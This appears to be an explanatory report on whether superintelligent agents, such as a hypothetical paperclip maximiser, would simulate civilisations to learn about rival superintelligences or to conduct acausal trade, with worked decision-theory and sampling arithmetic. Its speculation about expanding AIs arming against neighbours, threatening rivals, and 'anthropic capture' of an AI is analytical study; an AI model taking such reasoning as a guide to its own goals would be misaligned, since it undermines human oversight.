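# Whether superintelligent agents would simulate the civilisations they study, and whether they would heed messages from inside

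## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds humans at reasoning, planning and invention. A small literature, mostly philosophy, game theory and arguments on internet forums, is about whether such an agent would run computer simulations of whole civilisations, and whether the beings inside could get its attention. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only final goal is of no value to humans. Suppose one is spreading through space. It may eventually meet superintelligences built by other species, and it would benefit from knowing beforehand how strong they will be and what they will want. So it simulates thousands of civilisations like ours, each up to the point where the species builds its own superintelligence, and records the result. Someone in one of these simulations guesses that they are being simulated,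 and why, and writes a letter to the paperclip maximiser.

People have seriously proposed both parts of this scenario. Miller and Turchin argued in *Our Reality* (2025) that we probably live in such a simulation. In July of that year they published the letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*.

In this report, a simulation is a computation that reproduces a civilisation's development closely enough to answer the simulator's question about it. The simulator is the agent that runs the simulation, and the inhabitants are the beings inside it, whether or not they are conscious. A run is one execution of the simulation, from its starting state until the simulator stops it. Fidelity is how much of a real civilisation's physical and mental detail the simulation reproduces. Base reality is the world that nobody is simulating. A petition is a message in which inhabitants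 ask their simulator for something.

The story depends on four claims, and some could be true while others are false. First, the paperclip maximiser must have a motive to find out about civilisations. Since it cares for nothing in them, that motive must be instrumental, meaning that the knowledge serves some other goal. Second, running simulations must be a better way to find out than the alternatives. Third, the simulator must read what the inhabitants write, which it may not do if it wants only a few numbers from each run. Fourth, what it reads must give it some reason to act. A petition gets a result only if all four claims hold, so if each has an even chance, given the ones before it, the petition has a one in sixteen chance. Nobody has observed a superintelligence in this position, so we can check only the premises and the arithmetic.

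### Simulating and predicting

An agent could learn how a civilisation turns out by simulating it, or by predicting it with a model that leaves out most of the detail. An astronomer can predict where Jupiter will be next year from a few laws about orbits, without following its atoms. Tallinn (2012), one of the programmers behind Skype, used this example in his talk *Why Now?* and explained that the movements of the atoms mostly cancel out. He thought that something similar must hold for brains, since a single atom is unlikely to matter to a thought. Yet in the same talk he suggested that even a superintelligence might have to simulate in order to predict and plan. The disagreement over simulation as a method is about whether there is a shortcut through a civilisation's history, as there is through a planet's orbit. If there is, a capable agent will use it instead of simulating.

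The difference is partly one of degree. A weather forecast steps the atmosphere forward hour by hour, but in coarse blocks of air. A coarse model of a civilisation might step whole populations forward without representing individuals, or it might represent individuals in enough detail that they argue, vote and write letters. Only the second kind could produce petitions, because someone in the model has to write them. The simulated people could write them whether or not they feel anything.

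*Dreams of AIXI*, a forum post that was online by September 2010, argues that any powerful intelligence, whatever its goals, will run many simulations that approach the fidelity of real universes. The argument is based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that would have produced its observations so far and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. It then uses the weighted forecasts to choose its actions. Some of these programs describe whole universes, and according to the post, running them creates those universes.

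A superintelligent agent would not necessarily simulate the civilisations it studies. There are about 10^90 possible programs 300 bits long, but only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A commenter under the post made the general objection that a universe like ours has no room for a search through so many programs. Any agent that can exist in such a universe has to approximate AIXI, and the approximation could leave out the inhabitants.

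Simulation has a further difficulty when two agents are trying to understand each other. If each simulates the other in full, each simulation must contain a simulation of the agent running it, which contains another, without end. *Acausal normalcy* notes that written arguments or formal proofs about each other avoid this regress and need much less computation. Miller and Turchin also concede that directly estimating what kinds of AI evolved species build might take fewer resources than simulation, and they list this among the reasons their thesis may be false.

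### Bostrom's three alternatives

The best-known argument about simulated civilisations comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", published in 2003. A draft had been circulating for a couple of years by then, according to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. Bostrom considered ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilisation recreates its own past, and argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run ancestor simulations, almost none of those that survive choose to run a significant number, or we are almost certainly living in one.

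The reasoning is a count of people. Let p be the share of civilisations that reach the advanced stage, w the share of those that want to run ancestor simulations and do so, and n the average number that each willing civilisation runs. For every real history there are then p × w × n simulated ones. If real and simulated histories hold about the same number of people, the share of all such people who live in simulations is

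pwn / (pwn + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand survives, one in a thousand of the survivors is willing, and each willing one runs a billion simulations, then pwn is 1,000 and the simulated share is 99.9 per cent. Because n could be enormous, the share stays low only if p or w is tiny. If w were instead one in a trillion, the share would fall to about one in a million. The assumption about equal numbers of people may not hold, since civilisations that simulate might have had unusually small or large populations before they advanced, and Bostrom and Kulczycki published a patch for the argument in 2011.

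Asking whether superintelligent agents would simulate civilisations amounts to asking how large w is. Bostrom's argument does not settle this, and he says little about motive except that some wealthy individuals might want to run ancestor simulations and be free to do so. Twenty years later, Katsamakas (2023), in *Business models for the simulation hypothesis*, still described the incentives for running a simulation as "mainly unexplored". He insisted that even a rich and advanced civilisation would want to justify the expense.

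The simulators don't have to be our descendants. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) replaces Bostrom's three alternatives with two. Either we live in a simulation, or agents and processes that create simulations are absent or extremely rare in the universe. Human extinction then no longer counts against the hypothesis, because someone else could simulate us after we are gone. Earth might never have existed outside a computer, if a non-human intelligence is trying out different starting conditions for biological evolution. This version also avoids a circularity that critics found in the original. Bostrom projected future computing power from trends on Earth, but if Earth is a simulation, those trends are poor evidence about the simulator's machines. Turchin and colleagues need only the looser premise that computation takes fewer resources as technology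 develops, wherever that happens.

If we widen the field in this way, not every run bears on our own case. Someone who recreates their own past makes people like their ancestors in every run, but an alien who samples the range of possible civilisations spreads its runs over many kinds of creature. So n should count only the runs whose inhabitants are in a situation like ours.

Aliens might also want different things from their simulations. *Dreams of AIXI* distinguishes between simulations that posthumans run to look back at their own history, those that aliens run to study the past, and those that aliens run to look forward. In the last kind, an old civilisation finds a planet with life, simulates its future under various interventions, and uses the results to decide whether to interfere. A historian wants to know what happened, whereas an agent considering an intervention wants to know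 what would happen, and one wondering whom it will meet in space wants to know what tends to happen. For the last two purposes, simulating a civilisation that never existed can be as useful as simulating a real one.

The step from "most people like us are simulated" to "we are probably simulated" relies on anthropic reasoning, which is inference from the fact that one exists as a particular kind of observer. Philosophers disagree about its rules. One proposed rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who are in one's own situation. If two worlds are otherwise equally likely, but one contains a single such observer and the other contains a thousand, SIA favours the second by a thousand to one. It therefore favours worlds in which somebody simulates very many civilisations like ours, provided those worlds were not too improbable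 to begin with.

A superintelligence can apply the same reasoning to itself. It may conclude that it could be in a simulation whose makers reward or punish it, and behave accordingly. Influencing an AI through this belief is called anthropic capture, and it gives simulators a reason to run simulations besides gathering information.

### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* points out that they may not even have direct evidence that the other exists. For example, suppose two superintelligences are so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. One wants paperclips to exist, wherever they are, and the other wants the same for thumbtacks. Each has some ore that is poor for its own product but good for the other's. If one uses this ore to make the other's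 product, it loses 1 unit of value by its own standards and the other gains 3 by its own. If both do this, each ends up 2 units better off than if neither had. Neither will ever see what the other made, so each has to decide based on its model of the other.

What they should do depends on the theory of rational choice they follow. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause. The paperclip maximiser can't affect the other region, so it is better off by 1 if it withholds, whatever happens there. The thumbtack maker reasons the same way, and both end up with 0. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what its choice is evidence of. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) illustrates this with two artificial agents that have identical source code. Neither can affect the other, but what one does is strong evidence of what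 the other does. In the ore example, let a be the chance that the other agent helps if the first helps, and b the chance that it helps if the first withholds. Helping is worth 3a − 1 to the first agent and withholding is worth 3b, so an evidential reasoner helps when a − b is greater than 1/3. Logical decision theory is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. If the thumbtack maker predicts accurately and helps only if it expects help in return, the paperclip maximiser is in effect choosing between 2 and 0, so it helps.

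The evidential and logical theories often agree, but they can differ when a correlation does not depend on anyone's decision procedure. If a gene caused both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, deciding to abstain would be evidence that one lacked the gene, but it would not prevent cancer. A simple evidential reasoner abstains, while a logical one smokes. Neither theory makes an agent generous. A logical decision theorist who expects the same treatment whatever it does will keep its ore.

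The trade depends on accurate predictions, and simulation is one way to make them. An agent that wants to know what its distant partners value, and whether they would return a favour, could simulate those partners or the civilisations that produce them.

### The idea up to 2012

The component ideas were proposed before they were combined. In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter coined the term superrationality for cooperation between players who know that they reason alike. Turchin and colleagues recount that in 2001 the economist Robin Hanson advised people who may be simulated to live as interestingly as they can, so that the simulation's owners have a reason to keep it running. This was an early proposal for influencing a simulator from inside. Turchin and colleagues also cite work by Dainton from 2002, a year before Bostrom's paper came out, for the idea that an intelligence might simulate many possible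 civilisations to estimate which kinds exist in the universe.

Most of these writers asked what humans should believe or do, but *AIXI, draft 0.21*, a blog post from October 2007, considers how an artificial intelligence would evaluate an argument like Bostrom's. It describes a toy world in which beings evolve who can build such an AI. The world is a program made of a few physical laws followed by a string of random numbers.

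By 2012 the trading side had a settled name, acausal trade. EA Forum's *Acausal trade* dates the LessWrong wiki article on the subject to March of that year. A short story from about the same time was later republished by its author as *[REPOST] The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017). In the story, a newly built superintelligence works out that an older and stronger one almost certainly exists. It walls off part of its mind, simulates the rival it fears, and negotiates with it. The simulated rival says it is scared. The simulator puts the chance that the simulated rival can feel anything below 2 per cent, but bargains with it anyway. They agree that the stronger party in any future meeting will respect the weaker one's values, and that both will spare the species that other superintelligences might come from.

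The last clause depends on logical decision theory. The rival threatens to destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared its creators, although its creators would already have served their purpose by the time it could carry out the threat. It defends this by calling itself an algorithm whose output helps determine whether it ever exists. A reader replied in the comments that an agent weighing such a promise already exists, so it need not consider cases in which it was never built, and that a war to enforce the promise might get it killed. A causal decision theorist would say the same. The story's bargain requires superintelligences that reason as the rival does and expect one another to do so.

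The story has a simulated superintelligence but no simulated civilisation. Tallinn added one at the Singularity Summit in 2012, when he proposed that superintelligences would simulate the histories that led to each other's emergence as a substitute for travel and conversation.

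## Simulating civilisations to learn what other superintelligences are like

The superintelligences Tallinn describes simulate one another's histories because they can't travel or talk to each other. A paperclip maximiser might run such simulations out of caution. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of his talk had proposed in 2011 that superintelligences would simulate their origins to keep expansionist aliens from consuming their civilisation. The participant explained that studying origins helps a superintelligence understand what others it might meet. It has at least one example to start from, the species that built it, and by rerunning that history with changes it could learn what else the history might have produced.

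Turchin and colleagues generalised this motive in 2019. They argued that any alien intelligence needs to solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why it sees no other civilisations. There may be none, something may destroy most of them at a certain stage, or they may be hiding, and each possibility calls for different preparations. Simulating many possible civilisations, as Dainton suggested, could help the intelligence find the answer. Turchin and colleagues call this a Fermi simulation.

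### Miller and Turchin's premises

*Our Reality* is the most detailed case for this motive. Miller and Turchin's thesis has four premises:

1. Humans are likely to create a paperclip maximiser.
2. Humans are fairly typical of species that reach high technology, so paperclip maximisers are common.
3. A paperclip maximiser has instrumental reasons to devote significant resources to working out what other superintelligences it will meet.
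4. We are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most conscious observers like us.

The third premise concerns the motive for simulating civilisations. A superintelligence could in principle want almost anything, so a list of possible superintelligences is a poor guide to which ones will exist. But an evolved species has to build the first one in any region of space, and Miller and Turchin claim that there are far fewer possible evolved minds than possible artificial ones. The simulator therefore starts by simulating evolved species, then counts how often each kind of superintelligence results to estimate the probability of each kind of neighbour. It can use those probabilities to decide how much of its resources to devote to its military and what trades to prepare for.

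Miller and Turchin expect the simulator to give more weight in its tally to civilisations that arise early, because a superintelligence that started earlier will hold more space by the time anyone meets it. If it expands at a steady speed and nothing stops it, one that has been expanding for twice as long fills eight times the volume. They also expect the simulator to run few simulations of species wise enough to build only superintelligences that share their makers' values, since these superintelligences come in fewer varieties. Pollsters similarly interview fewer people in a district where everyone votes the same way, then correct for it in the total.

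One of the method's two weak points is the step from a small space of evolved minds to a manageable set of superintelligences. A single species might build very different superintelligences depending on which laboratory finishes first or how a training run happens to go. A commenter under *Our Reality* guessed that most of the variation comes from the species and its civilisation, and some from chance events shortly before the superintelligence is built. Nobody knows the proportions. If those events matter more than the species, knowing that the space of evolved minds is small does little to narrow the range of superintelligences.

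The other is that Miller and Turchin's simulator doesn't run the new superintelligence, because that could be dangerous. It infers how the superintelligence would behave from the civilisation that was about to build it. But if it can predict a superintelligence without running it, it might also be able to predict a civilisation of much simpler minds without simulating it. One possible reply is that an expert could infer a superintelligence's goal from its finished design, whereas nobody can foresee the thousands of accidents in a civilisation's history without simulating them. If that's right, the method works only if superintelligences are easier to predict than the societies that make them.

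### What the knowledge is worth

Suppose a superintelligence has one neighbour, which is hostile with probability 0.5. Arming uses 2 per cent of its resources and protects it completely. If it stays unarmed, a hostile neighbour will take 10 per cent and a peaceful one will take nothing. With no further information it should arm and keep 98 per cent, since staying unarmed would leave it with 95 per cent on average. If it could learn for certain whether the neighbour is hostile, it would arm only when necessary, keeping 98 per cent half the time and 100 per cent the other half, for an average of 99 per cent. So the information is worth at most 1 per cent of its resources.

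More generally, let h be the chance that the neighbour is hostile, c the cost of arming and L the loss that an unarmed agent suffers from a hostile neighbour. Perfect information is worth the smaller of c and hL, minus hc. With the same costs as before, this gives:

| Chance that the neighbour is hostile | Best choice without information | Kept without information | Kept with perfect information | Value of the information |
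|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | stay unarmed | 99.90% | 99.98% | 0.08% |
| 20% | either | 98.00% | 99.60% | 1.60% |
| 50% | arm | 98.00% | 99.00% | 1.00% |
| 99% | arm | 98.00% | 98.02% | 0.02% |

Information from these simulations is most useful to an agent that can't decide whether to arm, and almost useless to one that is already nearly sure what its neighbour is like.

Sampling civilisations is worth less than this, because it reveals only how common hostile superintelligences are, not whether a particular neighbour is hostile. Suppose the simulator thinks it equally likely that 10 per cent or 90 per cent of superintelligences are hostile. Its chance of a hostile neighbour is still 0.5, so without more information it arms and loses 2 per cent. If sampling shows that the figure is 10 per cent, it can stay unarmed and lose 1 per cent on average. If the figure is 90 per cent, it arms as before.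 Sampling therefore reduces the average loss from 2 per cent to 1.5, so it is worth half a per cent. If the two candidate figures were 40 and 60 per cent, the simulator would arm in either case and sampling would be worth nothing. In this example, sampling is useful only if it might show that fewer than one in five superintelligences is hostile.

Half a per cent of a very large territory is still a lot. Miller and Turchin imagine a paperclip maximiser with thousands of galaxies. If it has 100,000, half a per cent is 500 galaxies, and it needs to do the study only once, since it can copy the results to every part of its border. The stakes are therefore large enough to motivate the study, but the maximiser could still lose that motive if another method gives the same answer with less computing.

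Weapons can also be used to bargain. In Yvain's (2011) story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, the new superintelligence considers spending thousands of years building an arsenal, including weapons that make whole regions of space useless, so that it can negotiate a conditional surrender to its older rival instead of being annihilated. How large an arsenal it needs depends on what the rival wants and how much damage the rival would tolerate, so the simulator needs to learn about the rival's values as well as its hostility.

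Values matter even more for trade. *Our Reality* points out that superintelligences that can infer each other's values could avoid destructive conflicts and begin to trade before they meet. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) uses the term "values handshakes" for a proposed form of trade between superintelligences with different values. A paperclip maximiser that knows its neighbours will probably want thumbtacks can leave the thumbtack ore along the border alone and offer it later, whereas one that finds out only on arrival may have already used the ore. The arming example leaves out these gains, so it understates what the knowledge is worth to an agent that expects to trade.

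### How many runs it takes

If a simulator uses N independent runs to estimate the share p of civilisations that produce a certain kind of superintelligence, the typical error is √(p(1 − p)/N). If half of all civilisations produce that kind, 10,000 runs give an error of about half a percentage point. Halving the error requires four times as many runs.

Deciding whether to arm takes far fewer runs, because it depends only on whether more or less than 20 per cent of superintelligences are hostile. If the true share is 30 per cent, 400 runs give a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the simulator can be confident that the share is above 20 per cent. It would need tens of thousands of runs only if the share were very close to 20 per cent, and then it would hardly matter which way it decided.

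Finding rare kinds of superintelligence takes many more runs. If one civilisation in a million produces a certain kind, the chance that N runs all miss it is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N. The simulator therefore needs about 3 million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that kind at least once. With 10,000 runs, the chance is about 1 per cent. To estimate how common the kind is to within a tenth of the true figure, the simulator needs about a hundred sightings, which takes about 100 million runs.

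If a paperclip maximiser has a dozen neighbours, the chance that one of them is of this rare kind is about 1 in 83,000. Even if such a neighbour would take everything, the expected loss is only 12 millionths of the maximiser's resources, or a little over one galaxy out of 100,000. The maximiser should use no more than that on the search, and only if a warning would let it reduce the danger.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. The simulator could save computation by taking 100 species and running each one 100 times from a late starting point, without repeating the early evolution, but those runs would not be independent. If four-fifths of the variation comes from the species, the typical error for these 10,000 runs is about 4.5 points instead of half a point, because the repeats mostly add information about the same 100 species.

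More runs also can't correct wrong starting assumptions. To know how common a kind of superintelligence is in the real universe, the simulator must know how often each kind of planet and biology occurs there. If it overestimates the number of ocean worlds, a billion runs will give it a precise but wrong estimate. An agent that has spread through many galaxies could improve its assumptions by examining the simple life it finds on the way. A new agent has a sample of one, and would be wise to allow for an error of much more than half a point.

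So this motive supports thousands of runs more readily than billions, but thousands may be enough for Miller and Turchin's conclusion. If one civilisation in a hundred produces a superintelligence that carries out such a study, and each study has 10,000 runs, there are 100 simulated civilisations for every real one. The same ratio holds for civilisations like ours if the studies sample species in their real proportions and the runs contain as many people as real histories do.

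### Whether expanding civilisations meet

Miller and Turchin concede that a superintelligence might not have this motive at all. If intelligent life is rare enough and the expansion of the universe carries galaxies apart fast enough, a paperclip maximiser may work out that it will almost certainly never encounter another superintelligence, and so has none to arm against or trade with.

The best-known estimate of how often expanding civilisations meet comes from Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation loud, or "grabby", if it expands quickly, lasts, visibly changes the space it controls, and stops other civilisations like ours from arising there. Their model has three parameters:

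- **How steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time.** Life may have to pass several hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n of them, the chance of completing them all by time T is proportional to T to the power n. With six steps, a planet that has twice as long has 64 times the chance. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.
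- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** They estimate this by treating humanity's date as a typical one for the birth of such a civilisation, whether or not our own descendants expand.
- **How fast they expand.** We see no grabby civilisations in the sky. If they expanded slowly, many of them should look large from here. If they expand at close to the speed of light, most places from which someone could see them are places they have already taken. So Hanson and colleagues conclude that they are fast.

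With these values, they estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If these estimates are right, a paperclip maximiser should expect to have neighbours. In the model, each civilisation stops expanding where it meets another, but the model doesn't cover what else happens between them.

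According to the same paper, if grabby civilisations grow out of quiet ones, we should expect at least one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 becomes grabby. Miller and Turchin believe that civilisations like ours often turn into paperclip maximisers. If they are right, real civilisations at our stage are extremely scarce. A paperclip maximiser could then rarely learn about them by finding and watching them, which makes simulating them more attractive.

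Critics have mostly challenged the hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether we need them at all. The hard-steps model was originally meant to explain why humans appeared so late in Earth's habitable period, and the paper offers an alternative in which something like humans was a more predictable outcome of evolution. It doesn't claim to refute the hard steps. If the alternative is right, intelligent life could be more common than Hanson and colleagues assume. That would give a paperclip maximiser more neighbours, but it would also weaken the case for grabby aliens, which Hanson and colleagues use to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe.

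*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) does not use hard steps. Its three parameters are the rate at which galaxies produce some self-spreading technology, the speed at which it spreads, and the earliest date at which it can begin. For any galaxy, let X be the expected number of times such a technology would have arisen there or reached it by now. The share of galaxies taken over is then 1 − e^(−X). If the technology can start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spreads at one-tenth the speed of light, more than half of galaxies have been taken over by today if the rate is above about one per million galaxies. At nearly the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough, because the volume the technology reaches grows with the cube of its speed.

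Under Kipping's formula, the universe is partly filled only for a narrow range of rates. X is proportional to the rate, and the filled share goes from 5 per cent to 95 per cent as X rises from 0.05 to 3, a factor of about 60. We have no independent estimate of the rate that is nearly that accurate. It could be a million times too low for a partly filled universe, in which case an expanding superintelligence might well never meet anyone. Hanson and colleagues get a partly filled universe largely because they assume that our date is typical. Their numbers depend on grabby civilisations existing and on our being typical of their origins, so someone who doubts either assumption can reasonably doubt that there are any neighbours.

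*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without producing anything we could easily detect, so an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence against expansion than it seems. Hanson and colleagues also allow for something like this, and say expansion could then be slower. If a paperclip maximiser's neighbours are hidden, it can't simply look for them, so simulation becomes more useful.

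If its neighbours are visible, a superintelligence may be able to wait and observe them. Light from a civilisation that starts expanding a billion light years away at 90 per cent of the speed of light arrives about 110 million years before the civilisation does, if we ignore the stretching of space. That might be plenty of time to arm, and observations of the actual neighbour may be more useful than statistics about hypothetical ones. But the superintelligence could more easily learn from them how fast the neighbour expands and what it does to stars than what it would accept in a trade, and some of the border territory may already be in use by the time the neighbour is visible.

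Using the grabby aliens model to argue that we are simulated is also awkwardly circular. The model is fitted to our date in cosmic history and our empty sky, but according to *Our Reality*, most cosmic details are probably fake. Turchin and colleagues note that galaxies might exist only inside our simulation. If so, our astronomy is evidence about the simulator's universe only to the extent that the simulator copied that universe. A simulator that wants realistic results has some reason to copy the conditions in which real civilisations develop, but it could easily leave out or invent whatever lies beyond the nearest stars.

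### Whether there is anything to learn

Miller and Turchin's first reason for doubting their own thesis is that game theory might let all superintelligences predict one another without simulating the events that led to their creation. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) provides the usual terms for discussing this. Its orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Its instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in existence.

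If both are true, convergence weakens the military motive more than the trading one. Suppose every superintelligence attacks an unarmed neighbour whenever it would gain from it. The simulator can work this out from theory and put the chance of a hostile neighbour at 99 per cent, which makes the information worth 0.02 per cent of its resources. Strength might still vary, but it would depend mainly on how early a superintelligence started and how much space it has, and learning these doesn't require simulating anyone's politics. But the paperclip maximiser can't work out from general theory whether its neighbour's final goal is to make thumbtacks or hydrogen, and it needs to know this to make an offer.

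How far superintelligences converge is uncertain. *What can we say about the cosmic host* compares the study of superintelligence to astrobiology, which aspires to be a science but has nothing to experiment on, and warns that even our concepts may be inadequate. A paperclip maximiser would be somewhat better placed, since it could study itself. But it couldn't tell from one case which of its habits are universal, so a cautious simulator might run a few hundred civilisations to check whether the convergence it expects from theory occurs.

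A commenter under *Our Reality* thought humans aren't smart enough to come up with a superintelligence that the simulator hasn't already seen or thought of. Another asked how often a civilisation that could run such a simulation would have anything to learn from it, and was told that the resources needed are probably tiny compared with the value of learning about potential enemies and trading partners.

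Sampling would help the simulator learn how often each kind of superintelligence arises, though the first objection is correct that it may reveal no new kinds. The simulator may have thought of every kind that humans could build without knowing whether we build one kind in 3 per cent of cases or 60, just as I can list every possible outcome of an election and still want a poll. A good theory of how species and societies produce AI would make the runs redundant, and after enough runs the simulator would have one and do better to stop. So the motive is strongest for a young superintelligence that has untested theories about its neighbours.

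Miller and Turchin's remaining doubts are about whether we are in one of these simulations, even if someone runs them. Efficient simulations may contain no conscious observers. The universe may also be infinite, with infinitely many copies of us in paperclip maximisers' simulations, in base reality and elsewhere, in which case we could not tell which situation is more likely by counting observers. Their last two reasons for doubt are that we are not in a computer simulation and that we are not going to create a paperclip maximiser.

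If humans don't create a paperclip maximiser, we have less reason to think that paperclip maximisers are common, but the motive for simulating civilisations remains. As another commenter pointed out, a superintelligence that shares its makers' values and expands through space also wants to know whom it will meet. The arming example doesn't depend on what the agent does with the resources it keeps.

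### Philosophy, history and entertainment

Another reason Miller and Turchin list is that people like us may appear in a huge number of simulations that have nothing to do with rival superintelligences. A simulator might want to learn something else from a civilisation, or might not be trying to learn anything.

In a comment on *Our Reality*, the commenter who thought humans too limited to produce a novel superintelligence suggested that a civilisation is simulating us in order to solve philosophy. Other civilisations' attempts could give it new ideas and expose blind spots in its own approach. They might even answer some questions directly, such as whether all sufficiently advanced civilisations arrive at the same values or the same decision theory. If a thousand independent civilisations all settled on one decision theory, their agreement would be a kind of evidence no single tradition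 can produce by itself. A paperclip maximiser could want this too, since it has to decide how to treat distant agents whose behaviour it can only predict.

One objection is that we are bad at philosophy. Someone replied that creating many universes full of bad philosophy is a poor way to solve philosophical problems, and that the simulators would get better work out of us if they shared what they know. The first commenter answered that the simulators might fear their own approach is wrong but too attractive for anyone who discovers it to give up. As a small example, the commenter said that analytic and continental philosophers can't appreciate each other's work. The simulators might therefore let separate traditions develop to their conclusions before bringing them together to debate. Or they may help in most of their simulations, find that those civilisations quickly reach dead ends, and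 leave a few like ours to explore for longer without help.

This explains the simulators' silence a little too easily, since it would account equally well for simulators who help and simulators who don't. But the proposal has an advantage over Miller and Turchin's. A search for ideas has to represent individual thinkers in enough detail for them to have ideas, whereas a study of rival superintelligences can stop once the frequencies are clear. The search would also give the simulator a reason to read what the thinkers write.

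Bostrom's ancestor simulations suggest historical research as the motive. Harris argues in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that an advanced civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own evolutionary history. A historian does seem to need fewer runs than a statistician, because there is only one past to reconstruct and extra runs help only where the records leave several possibilities open.

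Aliens might have more use for our history than our descendants do. In the discussion of *Dreams of AIXI*, a commenter took alien historical simulations to be ones that aliens run after they meet a more mature humanity and look into its past. For a paperclip maximiser, this would be a second stage of its intelligence work. It samples many possible civilisations before contact to learn what neighbours are usually like, and once it knows which neighbour it has, it can look for the histories that would lead to exactly that one. This could tell it what that neighbour wants, which would bring it closer to the perfect information in the arming example than any general survey. Turchin and colleagues mention a version in which we would no longer be a threat, because aliens reach Earth long after our extinction, find human DNA and recreate us, perhaps in a simulation.

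Katsamakas treats running a simulation as a business question. An organisation might run a simulated universe as an internal project for education, historical research, entertainment, a museum exhibit, or data to train machine learning systems. It might also sell access, by subscription or for a single fee, or open the simulation as a platform on which others build. He assumes that the operator wants a clear answer to a well-defined problem and won't waste time. A simulation that took fifteen billion years to run would look unproductive, which he counts as possible evidence against the hypothesis. This evidence is weak, because the operator might run the simulation faster than real time or might have started it recently with a ready-made past.

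Commercial simulation requires customers, and a paperclip maximiser that has taken over its region may have none. It also doesn't get bored, so only simulators who enjoy things, such as aliens or our own descendants, would simulate civilisations for entertainment. They could invent species as well as copy real ones. Turchin and colleagues observe that humans fill computer games with creatures that never existed. Such simulations could be common even if Miller and Turchin are right that our own world is too cruel and too badly plotted to be entertainment.

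Entertainment could produce by far the most simulations. Each further run adds less to a study of rival superintelligences, and the whole organisation can share one set of results. An audience of a trillion, however, might want a trillion different worlds, and new ones the next year. If a few civilisations have audiences like that, their simulations could outnumber all those that paperclip maximisers run for research, though research simulations might each contain many more people.

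## Simulating civilisations to trade with those out of reach

In 2012, Tallinn suggested that a superintelligence could make interactive copies of other superintelligences it will never meet, and talk to those copies on its own computers. A paperclip maximiser that simulates civilisations to prepare for its neighbours, by contrast, expects to meet them one day. Tallinn said that light is slow for a mind that thinks very fast. An answer from the nearest large galaxy would take about five million years. Signals can't reach other universes at all, and travelling in search of someone to talk to would waste a great deal of energy.

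Tallinn assumed that everything in the universe, including superintelligences, results from a computation that the universe's atoms carry out. An agent that talks to a distant mind is then examining and interacting with the results of that computation, and it could get the same results by running the computation at home. To find out which minds are worth copying, it would simulate many physically possible superintelligences, along with the histories that lead to them, and keep the most interesting or useful ones. If two superintelligences each talked to an accurate copy of the other, he thought, this could be indistinguishable from a conversation between the originals.

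Running a copy of B lets superintelligence A trade with B only if B has also considered A. Suppose B never has. The copy may give A a proof that A had not found, but B gets nothing in return and nothing changes where B lives. A also learns less than it would from a conversation with B. The copy can work out what follows from the assumptions A used to build it, but it can't report news from B's region or even confirm that B exists.

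For an exchange, B must also be simulating or predicting A. Suppose a million superintelligences each choose a thousand partners at random. The chance that any given partner of A's has also chosen A is one in a thousand, so A spends nearly all its time with copies of minds that have not chosen it. The superintelligences could do better if they all followed a shared rule, such as concentrating on the thousand most common kinds of superintelligence. Those kinds would then all choose one another, and the rest would be left out.

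Even then there are two conversations, one in each region, and they match only if each copy hears exactly what the original hears. A and B can still reach a bargain if the conversations differ in wording, as long as both arrive at the same terms. But B can't send anything to A and can only make paperclips where it is, so this apparent communication is useful to a paperclip maximiser mainly for arranging acausal trade.

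### What a trader has to know

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) proposed a form of this trade that doesn't require choosing a partner. It combined Hofstadter's superrationality with the view from physics that we probably live in a very large universe or a multiverse, which should contain many agents who reason as we do. If we care about what happens where they live, we can take their values into account. Doing so can't affect them, but it is evidence that they take ours into account too.

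To trade in this way, an agent needs to know what the distant agents value, how common each set of values is, and how strongly their decisions correlate with its own. In the earlier ore example, suppose N superintelligences are split equally among k final goals, and each cares about its goal being achieved everywhere. Each has ore that would yield 1 unit for its own goal or 3 units for other goals, and an agent that cooperates spreads its 3 units evenly over the goals it doesn't share. Let r be the amount by which one agent's cooperation raises the probability that any given other agent cooperates.

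If the paperclip maximiser cooperates, it should expect about rN more agents to cooperate than if it doesn't. They add 3rN/k units of paperclips. But one in k of them is a paperclip maximiser too, and by giving up their own ore these cost the cause rN/k. After subtracting the 1 unit that it gives up itself, the net gain is

2rN/k − 1.

So cooperation is worthwhile when rN is greater than k/2. With a thousand different goals and a correlation of one in a million, that requires more than 500 million superintelligences. A large universe makes up for a weak correlation, so Oesterheld's argument relies on physics that suggests the universe is large.

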